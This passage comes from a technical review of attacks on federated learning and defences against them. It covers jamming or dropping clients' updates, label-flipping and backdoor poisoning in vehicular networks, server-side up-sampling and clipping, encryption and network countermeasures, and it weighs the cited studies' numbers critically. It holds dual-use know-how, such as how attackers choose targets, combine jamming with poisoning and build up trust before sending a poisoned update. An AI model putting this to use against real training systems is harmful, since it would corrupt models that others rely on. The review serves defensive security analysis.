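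| Nodes poisoned | None jammed | 25 jammed | 47 jammed | 70 jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 73.8% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| 47 | 66.2% | 48.4% | 47.2% | 47.3% |
| 70 | 53.1% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 52.6% |

The attacks clearly compound in the middle row. Jamming 20 nodes alone lowered accuracy to 77.6% and jamming 30 to 76.9%, so jamming 25 would presumably lower it by about three points. If the losses added up, poisoning 47 nodes and jamming 25 should leave accuracy at about 63%. Measured accuracy was 15 points lower, a much larger excess loss than in Severi and colleagues' direct test with a server.

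With 25 nodes poisoned, the accuracy losses from poisoning and jamming roughly added up. With 70 poisoned, jamming 47 nodes weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 53.1% to 56.2%.

Demir and colleagues attribute this to the kind of nodes involved. An attacker who poisons 70 of 94 nodes reaches many that were already inaccurate. Because there are only two labels, flipping them can accidentally improve a model that was often wrong. Other nodes have misleading models, and jamming them keeps those models from spreading.

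Demir and colleagues' quarantine explanation is plausible, but it requires jamming to cut a node's outgoing connections as well as its incoming ones. They define jamming as severing the incoming connections, which would leave the node able to send its misleading model to others.

Accidental improvement is a weaker explanation when the attacker flips each label with a probability of one half, because the labels are then pure noise and cannot correct a bad model. Yet when 25 nodes were jammed, accuracy was 70.8% with 70 nodes poisoned, much higher than the 60.0% with only 47 poisoned. The paper gives no error margins, so it is hard to tell how much of this pattern, or of the three-point rise in the table, comes from chance.

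### Choosing targets that an attacker can observe

An attacker would not normally know which vehicles are most accurate, since that requires access to their models and test data. Demir and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks on nodes ranked by properties an attacker might observe over the air, such as the number of neighbours. In these tests, the attacker jammed and poisoned the same nodes.

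| Nodes attacked, by number of neighbours | Jamming only | Poisoning only | Both | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76.3% | 72.0% | 72.6% | 68.3% |
| 47 | 73.5% | 64.1% | 64.9% | 57.6% |
| 70 | 69.0% | 53.6% | 56.0% | 42.6% |

Without a central server, jamming and poisoning no longer compound sharply. Demir and colleagues tested three ways of ranking nodes and three numbers of attacked nodes, flipping either half or all of the labels. In all 18 combinations, accuracy under the combined attack was higher than the sum of the separate effects would predict. When the attacker flipped every label, adding jamming made the poisoning less effective in eight of nine cases. This supports the quarantine explanation, because every jammed node was also poisoned.

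The attacks are also very large, since even 25 nodes are more than a quarter of those with data. The average includes the poisoned nodes' own models, so it doesn't isolate the harm to honest vehicles. The tests use one dataset and measure overall accuracy on two labels, so they don't show how a joint attack would affect a single class among ten.

A later study on the same data, *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025), does separate the two labels. The attacker relabelled malicious messages as benign so that the vehicles would miss real attacks. When the attacker did this to all the malicious messages at the 25 nodes with the largest connected groups, the vehicles missed 56% of malicious messages. With 70 nodes, they missed 84%.

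The same study tested a backdoor triggered by a false position. When a vehicle trained alone, altering about a tenth of its data made it miss 94% of triggered messages. In decentralised training, poisoning ten of the 94 nodes gave an average miss rate across the network of little more than 20%, and the attacker had to poison about 70 nodes to reach 90%. Demir and colleagues take this as evidence of resilience, but they compare one poisoned node with an average over many healthy ones. If the nodes trained separately and only the poisoned ones missed triggered messages, the average would be about 10% with ten nodes poisoned and about 70% with 70. By this rough measure, sharing models protected the poisoned nodes but spread the backdoor to others.

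Syros and colleagues needed only three malicious nodes out of 60, but those nodes boosted their updates and the graph never changed. The attacker in the vehicle study only altered training data.

### When jamming helps the poison

Jamming should strengthen a poisoning attack when it blocks honest models that would have corrected the poisoned ones but lets the poisoned ones through. It should weaken the attack when it cuts off the poisoned nodes or separates them from honest nodes they would otherwise have reached. With a central server, an attacker can avoid weakening its own attack by not jamming the clients it controls, but without one it must also keep open the routes that carry its models through honest nodes.

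Two experiments with random failures fit this account. Syros and colleagues made each node miss updates from two, four or six of its neighbours, in a graph where nodes averaged 12 neighbours. This generally helped the backdoor when the model's accuracy was 80% or 90%, but made no difference at 95% or above. Even after six failures, most nodes would still have had several working links, so the false models could keep spreading with fewer honest updates to dilute them. Syros and colleagues suggest that an attacker could cause such failures deliberately, but they tested only random ones.

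Piaseczny and colleagues instead removed nodes and links from sparser graphs after the attacker had chosen its positions. On geometric graphs, accuracy under their stronger attack was 21.9% when 10% of nodes and 2% of links failed, and 27.6% when 30% of nodes and 20% of links failed. On the sparse graph with hubs, random placement did more damage than careful placement in all but the mildest setting. The failures could break that graph into separate pieces and leave malicious nodes with few others to reach. Some malicious nodes may also have failed, which would weaken the attack too.

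The same amount of jamming could therefore help a poisoner in a dense network and hinder it in a sparse one. None of these studies tests an attacker that knows the graph and chooses which links to jam so that its own models still get through, although this attacker would benefit most.

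## Defences at the server and in the network

A central server can choose which clients take part in each round, whereas a node in a decentralised network has to work with whatever its neighbours send. In up-sampling, a defence proposed by Severi and colleagues, the server more often selects clients whose updates improved the model's performance on a chosen class.

### How up-sampling works

The server scores clients in the same way as the network attacker, using its own examples of the class it wants to protect. It proceeds as follows:

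1. For T_S rounds, it selects clients at random and scores them.
2. It chooses the k_S clients with the highest average scores.
3. It raises the selection probability of each chosen client from 1/n to λ/n, where n is the number of clients and λ is the up-sampling factor.
4. It lowers the probability of every other client to (n − k_S·λ)/(n² − k_S·n), so that the probabilities still add up to 1.
5. It repeats the ranking in every later round.

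Severi and colleagues set λ to 2. With 60 clients, 15 of them chosen, each chosen client's probability of being drawn rises from 1/60 to 1/30, and each other client's falls to 1/90. The chosen group's share of the draws rises from 25% to 50%.

These probabilities are for a single draw. If a server must draw ten different clients per round, the average number of chosen clients among them rises from 2.5 to about 4.7 instead of 5.

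### Why some useful clients must still get through

If the attacker blocks five of the 15 target clients and the server has no defence, the other ten supply 18% of the updates that arrive. If the server up-samples all 15, those ten receive a third of the draws, the five blocked clients receive a sixth, and all other clients receive half. The ten then supply 40% of the updates that arrive.

In the earlier illustration, an update from a target client raised the model's score for the class by 4 and any other update lowered it by 1. The average change was +0.25 without an attack and −0.1 with five target clients blocked. Up-sampling raises it to 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = +1, so the model would learn the class faster than it did before the attack.

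If the attacker blocks all 15 clients that hold the target class, half of the draws go to clients whose updates never arrive, and the target clients' share is zero whatever the factor. The defence tests do not include this case. In those tests, the attacker blocks ten clients on EMNIST when 15 hold the target class, and five on the other two datasets. Severi and colleagues suggest that a server could also recruit new clients with data from the affected group, which is realistic for a phone network but much less so for a group of hospitals.

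### Recovery when the attacker only drops updates

The table shows final target accuracy with 15 target clients when the server up-samples and the attacker only drops updates.

| Dataset | Class | No attack, no defence | Plaintext | Encrypted | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 0 | 80% | 71% | 89% | 84% |
| | 1 | 96% | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| | 9 | 75% | 59% | 85% | 80% |
| FashionMNIST | 0 | 47% | 62% | 71% | 70% |
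| | 1 | 95% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| | 9 | 87% | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| DBPedia | 0 | 54% | 82% | 84% | 81% |
| | 1 | 87% | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| | 9 | 60% | 91% | 94% | 91% |

The recovery is largest on DBPedia. Without a defence, the plaintext attack left accuracy on class 1 at 17%, and up-sampling brought it back to 96%. Accuracy stays below its original level only on EMNIST in the plaintext setting. When fewer clients hold the class, the defence has fewer clients to up-sample. With nine target clients on EMNIST, dropping cut accuracy on class 1 from 92% to 25%, and up-sampling restored it to 76%.

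There is little sign that favouring one class harms the others under dropping alone. On class 9 of DBPedia, target accuracy under encryption ended 34 points above the original. With 14 classes, that gain alone should raise overall accuracy by 2.4 points, and overall accuracy rose from 94% to 96%.

### Whether the defence beats the original model

Severi and colleagues emphasise that the defended model often does better than the model without an attack. Under encryption, the average gain is about 7 points on EMNIST, 11 on FashionMNIST and 25 on DBPedia. But only the defended server favours the target class, and Severi and colleagues note that up-sampling can help even without an attack when too few clients hold a class. They do not report a test of up-sampling without an attack, so the effect of protection cannot be separated from the effect of favouring the class.

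The encrypted results on EMNIST come closest to the missing test, because the attack had so little effect there. Dropping lowered accuracy on class 0 from 80% to 76%, and up-sampling then raised it to 89%. Only about four of those 13 points can be recovery from the attack. The other nine or so probably come from favouring the class. Some of that gain may be faster learning, since the undefended model was still improving on this digit when training stopped at round 100.

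The same figures suggest that the plaintext attack harms the defended model more than it appears to. A server that up-samples class 0 should reach at least 89% without an attack, but it reached 71% under the plaintext attack. The attack therefore seems to lower the result by at least 18 points, while a comparison with the original 80% gives a drop of only nine. This reasoning does not help on DBPedia, where the encrypted attack was about as strong as the plaintext one.

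An operator who only wants the model to work for a neglected group has little reason to care where the gain comes from. The source is important for judging security, though, because a server that already favours rare classes for other reasons would gain less from adopting the defence.

### Adding clipping against poison

Up-sampling alone fails when the attacker also sends poisoned updates. In the plaintext tests, final target accuracy was between 0% and 28%. Doubling how often the server selects honest target clients cannot make up for poisoned updates multiplied by ten. Clipping removes that multiplication, and the next table gives the results of using up-sampling and clipping against combined dropping and poisoning.

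| Dataset | Class | No attack, no defence | Plaintext | Encrypted | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 0 | 80% | 35% | 71% | 63% |
| | 1 | 96% | 51% | 94% | 84% |
| | 9 | 75% | 40% | 71% | 61% |
| FashionMNIST | 0 | 47% | 58% | 69% | 65% |
| | 1 | 95% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| | 9 | 87% | 89% | 92% | 85% |
| DBPedia | 0 | 54% | 77% | 79% | 77% |
| | 1 | 87% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| | 9 | 60% | 62% | 76% | 70% |

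On DBPedia, the two defences reinforce each other far more clearly than the two attacks do. Clipping alone left accuracy at 0% for every class, and up-sampling alone left no class above 5%. Together they raised accuracy to between 62% and 95%. Clipping limits the size of each update, so the additional honest target clients that up-sampling brings into each round can outweigh the poisoners.

Up-sampling may reduce accuracy on the other classes in EMNIST. Under encryption, adding it to clipping raised accuracy on digit 0 from 44% to 71%. That gain alone should have raised overall accuracy by nearly three points, but overall accuracy stayed at 92%. There was no such loss with digit 1, so this may be chance.

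### The information advantage

The three settings differ in what each side can learn about individual clients.

| Setting | What the attacker can score | What the server can score | EMNIST class 1 with both defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | Each client's update | Each client's update | 51% |
| Encrypted | Only whole rounds | Each client's update | 94% |
| Secure aggregation | Only whole rounds | Only whole rounds | 84% |

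Encryption gives the server an advantage over a network attacker because the server can still decrypt and read the updates. The server can identify target clients about as well as an attacker who sees unencrypted updates, while the network attacker has to guess from whole rounds and often blocks the wrong clients.

The first two rows differ in the attacker's information but not the server's. Averaged over the three classes, hiding updates from the attacker improved the result by 37 points on EMNIST, 5 on FashionMNIST and 6 on DBPedia. The last two rows differ in the server's information, and hiding updates from the server worsened the result by 9, 4 and 3 points. With four runs per result, the smaller differences could be chance. The large gap on EMNIST fits the identification results, since the attacker who saw only encrypted updates found the smallest share of target clients on that dataset.

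### Weak points of up-sampling

This defence requires knowing which class to protect, and protecting several at once soon uses up the available draws. If two classes each depend on a different 15 of the 60 clients, a factor of 2 gives those 30 clients every draw and the other 30 none. A lower factor avoids this but protects each class less.

Up-sampling could also expose the clients it favours. With 15 of 60 clients chosen, each chosen client takes part in nine or ten of 30 rounds on average, and each of the others in three or four. An attacker who counts encrypted uploads could pick out most of the chosen clients without the model or any examples of the class. The attacker in the experiments ignores these counts, so the results do not account for this risk. To hide the difference, the server could invite the other clients just as often and discard the extra updates, but it would then need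 about 19 clients per round instead of ten.

A malicious client could exploit the ranking by building up a good score before it attacks. If it trains honestly for ten rounds, improving the loss by 0.30 each time, and then sends a poisoned update that worsens the loss by 0.30, its average improvement is still about 0.25. The server may therefore keep selecting it twice as often as under random selection. A backdoor is even harder to catch this way, because the client can improve the model on ordinary examples of the class while training it to respond to a trigger.

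A server that uses secure aggregation may accidentally favour poisoners, since it gives every client in a round the same score. On FashionMNIST, up-sampling without clipping left target accuracy at 17–24% under encryption but at 4–6% with secure aggregation. Severi and colleagues do not report which clients the server chose, so this explanation is a guess.

The poisoning clients in Severi and colleagues' tests follow a fixed plan throughout training. Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, argue that most defences assume attackers who are static or act independently. In their attack, a malicious server coordinates the compromised clients in real time. Some clients damage the whole model, others pursue a particular target, and all adjust their updates to evade the defence. They also propose a detector that uses a client's past updates to estimate what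 its honest update would be. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) likewise lists fixed attacker behaviour as a common assumption among defences, and heavy overhead and poor results on uneven data as common weaknesses. Severi and colleagues did not test up-sampling against a coordinated attacker that adapts during training.

### Servers that tolerate missing updates

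A server can also change how it combines the updates it receives. *MimiC* (Sun, Mao and Zhang, 2023) shows that plain federated averaging may never converge when clients drop out arbitrarily, because the average of the received updates differs from the update that all clients would have produced. In the proposed method, the server uses earlier updates to correct each one it receives, so that the average is closer to that full update. The paper proves that training converges with this correction if the learning rates are suitable. The method addresses ordinary dropouts. If an attacker blocked the same clients for the rest of training, the server's information about them would become increasingly out of date.

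*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* recommends that the server wait until enough updates have arrived for its aggregation rule to be safe. In the earlier example, with Krum and three malicious clients among the ten selected, the server would wait for nine updates. If an attacker blocks five of 60 clients, about one round in five falls short of nine. The server could make up the difference by collecting more updates, but none of them would come from the blocked clients. A minimum therefore helps against poisoning in small rounds but does little to protect a class that an attacker is trying to erase.

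The same paper recommends limiting the influence of clients that take part much more often than honest clients normally would. This would curb a poisoner who joins many rounds, but it conflicts with up-sampling, which deliberately makes useful clients take part unusually often. A server that uses both would have to compare how often each client takes part with how often the server invited it.

### Measures in the network

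Existing network defences include detecting faulty paths, building resilient overlays and securing routing protocols. Severi and colleagues consider these generally ineffective against stealthy dropping, and note that the operator of a federated system often doesn't control the network. But the operator does control the software on the clients and the server, which is enough to implement several useful measures.

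| Measure | What it addresses | Main cost | Evidence from federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated encryption | Reading, altering and forging updates | A little computation and traffic | Severi and colleagues simulate an attacker who cannot read updates |
| Padding | Guessing the model from the size of its updates | 14% to 89% more traffic | Shuvo and colleagues still identify 79.8% of samples |
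| Cover traffic, random delays and relays | Linking updates to their senders | More traffic and slower delivery | *UnlinkableDFL* tests them against an attacker who only observes |
| Multiple paths | Blocking at a single point | Up to one extra copy of the update per path | No test by Severi and colleagues |
| Monitoring for selective loss | Repeated blocking of the same clients | A record of each client's failures | No test by Severi and colleagues |
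| Retries | Short interruptions | Longer rounds | Mwanje and colleagues' packet-loss tests, which rely on TCP resending |

Authenticated encryption is the least resource-intensive measure, and the others are of limited use without it. However, it protected EMNIST far better than DBPedia against dropping attacks.

**Padding and traffic shaping.** Shuvo and colleagues tested padding against their 5G fingerprinting attack by compressing each update where possible and then padding it to 5 or 10 megabytes. The attack failed on every CNN sample at 5 megabytes but identified 85.2% at 10 megabytes. It identified every RNN sample at both sizes, presumably because the timing of the rounds had not changed. *FLARE* suggests randomising the update schedule as well, although this adds delay. Zaman, Gauravaram and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT*, argue more generally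 that designers have to consider this kind of leakage together with the network that carries the updates.

None of this would hinder the dropping attack much, because padding hides how much a client sends, and the attacker only needs to know whether the client took part. Hiding participation requires dummy uploads from clients that the server did not select. If all 60 clients upload every round instead of just ten of them, traffic grows sixfold. The unselected clients also have to imitate the download and the pause for training.

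A small federation could instead have every client train in every round, which would defeat the scoring used by an attacker who cannot read the encrypted updates. But the attacker could recreate the differences between rounds by blocking one client at a time and watching how the model changes.

**Cover traffic and relays.** *UnlinkableDFL* hides the sender of an update in a decentralised network. Each node cuts its model into fragments of equal size, adds dummy packets when it has too few to send, shuffles them, and releases each after a random delay. The packets then travel through several other nodes by separate routes. In tests, an observer could link packets to senders no better than by guessing. Most of the overhead came from the delays and forwarding.

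The threat model does not cover packet dropping, but resending lost fragments could help against it. The recipient confirms each fragment through an anonymous return route, and if no confirmation arrives, the sender tries again by a new route. A relay that drops packets would then have to be on the new route too to block the fragment. This does not help a node if the attacker controls its only internet connection.

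**Multiple paths.** A phone could send its update over both Wi-Fi and its mobile connection, and a server could accept updates at addresses on different networks. If an attacker has a one in four chance of controlling each of two paths, and the paths are independent, it has a one in 16 chance of controlling both. Real paths are often not fully independent, because they may meet at the same provider or just before the server. Multiple paths also don't protect against malware on the client, which can block the update before it leaves.

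**Monitoring for selective loss.** A server can watch for clients that repeatedly fail to respond. If an ordinary client misses 5% of its invitations, and each failure is independent, it has about a one in three million chance of missing five in a row. A server that picks ten of 60 clients per round would invite each client five times in about 30 rounds, or about 16 for an up-sampled client. Real failures are less regular. A phone that fails half the time will miss five invitations in a row about 3% of the time, so the server should compare each client with its own past record. In a large phone network, a device may take part only once, so the server would have to compare groups instead, such as the customers of different internet providers.

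An attacker could avoid detection by letting some updates through, but this weakens the attack. Huang and colleagues found that training hardly suffered when their largest site took part in only 75% of rounds. Reducing its participation from 50% to 25% caused a larger loss, almost 10%. They tested random absences at three sites, so a rare class might suffer sooner.

Retrying a connection can defeat an attacker who breaks it only occasionally, for example by forging a TCP control message. If the attacker blocks a client continuously, the server must either delay the round or continue without that client. The operator could allow extra time only for clients that have already missed several rounds, so that an attack on a few clients delays only some rounds.

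### Hiding updates from the server or inspecting them

Clients have good reasons to hide their updates from the server. A server could reconstruct training examples from them, and *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026) uses motion-sensor data from vehicles to study how a server can identify which client sent an update. But the server needs to see individual updates to clip them, compare them or score their senders. P V and colleagues make the related point that the usual defences of centralised training do not carry over easily, because they rely on inspecting data or controlling participants.

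On an encrypted connection, secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server but does not further restrict the network attacker, who could not read them anyway. If the attacker only drops updates, this weakens the defence moderately, because the server can still score whole rounds and choose which clients to invite. In the tests with up-sampling and 15 target clients, target accuracy was at most five points lower with secure aggregation than with encryption alone. On EMNIST with nine or 12 target clients, the gap reached ten points.

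Secure aggregation weakens the defence much more when the attack includes poisoning. The 84% on EMNIST class 1 depends on clipping, and Severi and colleagues do not explain how a server would clip updates that it cannot see. A server with basic secure aggregation could use only up-sampling, which on its own gave 0% for the same class.

A malicious client could ignore a request to clip its own update. Clients could instead attach a zero-knowledge proof, showing the server that the hidden update is within the size limit without revealing anything else about it. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues include federated learning with such proofs in their survey. The proofs add work for every client and limit only an update's size, so a small update in a harmful direction still passes.

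Other designs reveal a little more to the server. In the group testing method of Xhemrishi and colleagues, the server sees the combined updates of overlapping groups of clients. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* has each client report its training loss along with its update, and the server looks for unusual changes in the loss without examining the update. The loss reveals much less about the client's data than the update does, but a malicious client can report a false value.

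In *UnlinkableDFL*, hiding the sender prevents a node from recording which neighbours have helped, sent poisoned fragments or stopped responding. The node can still apply a rule such as Krum to the fragments it combines. With secure aggregation, the server still has to know who dropped out in order to remove their masks, so it can monitor for selective loss and ask for retries without seeing any individual update.
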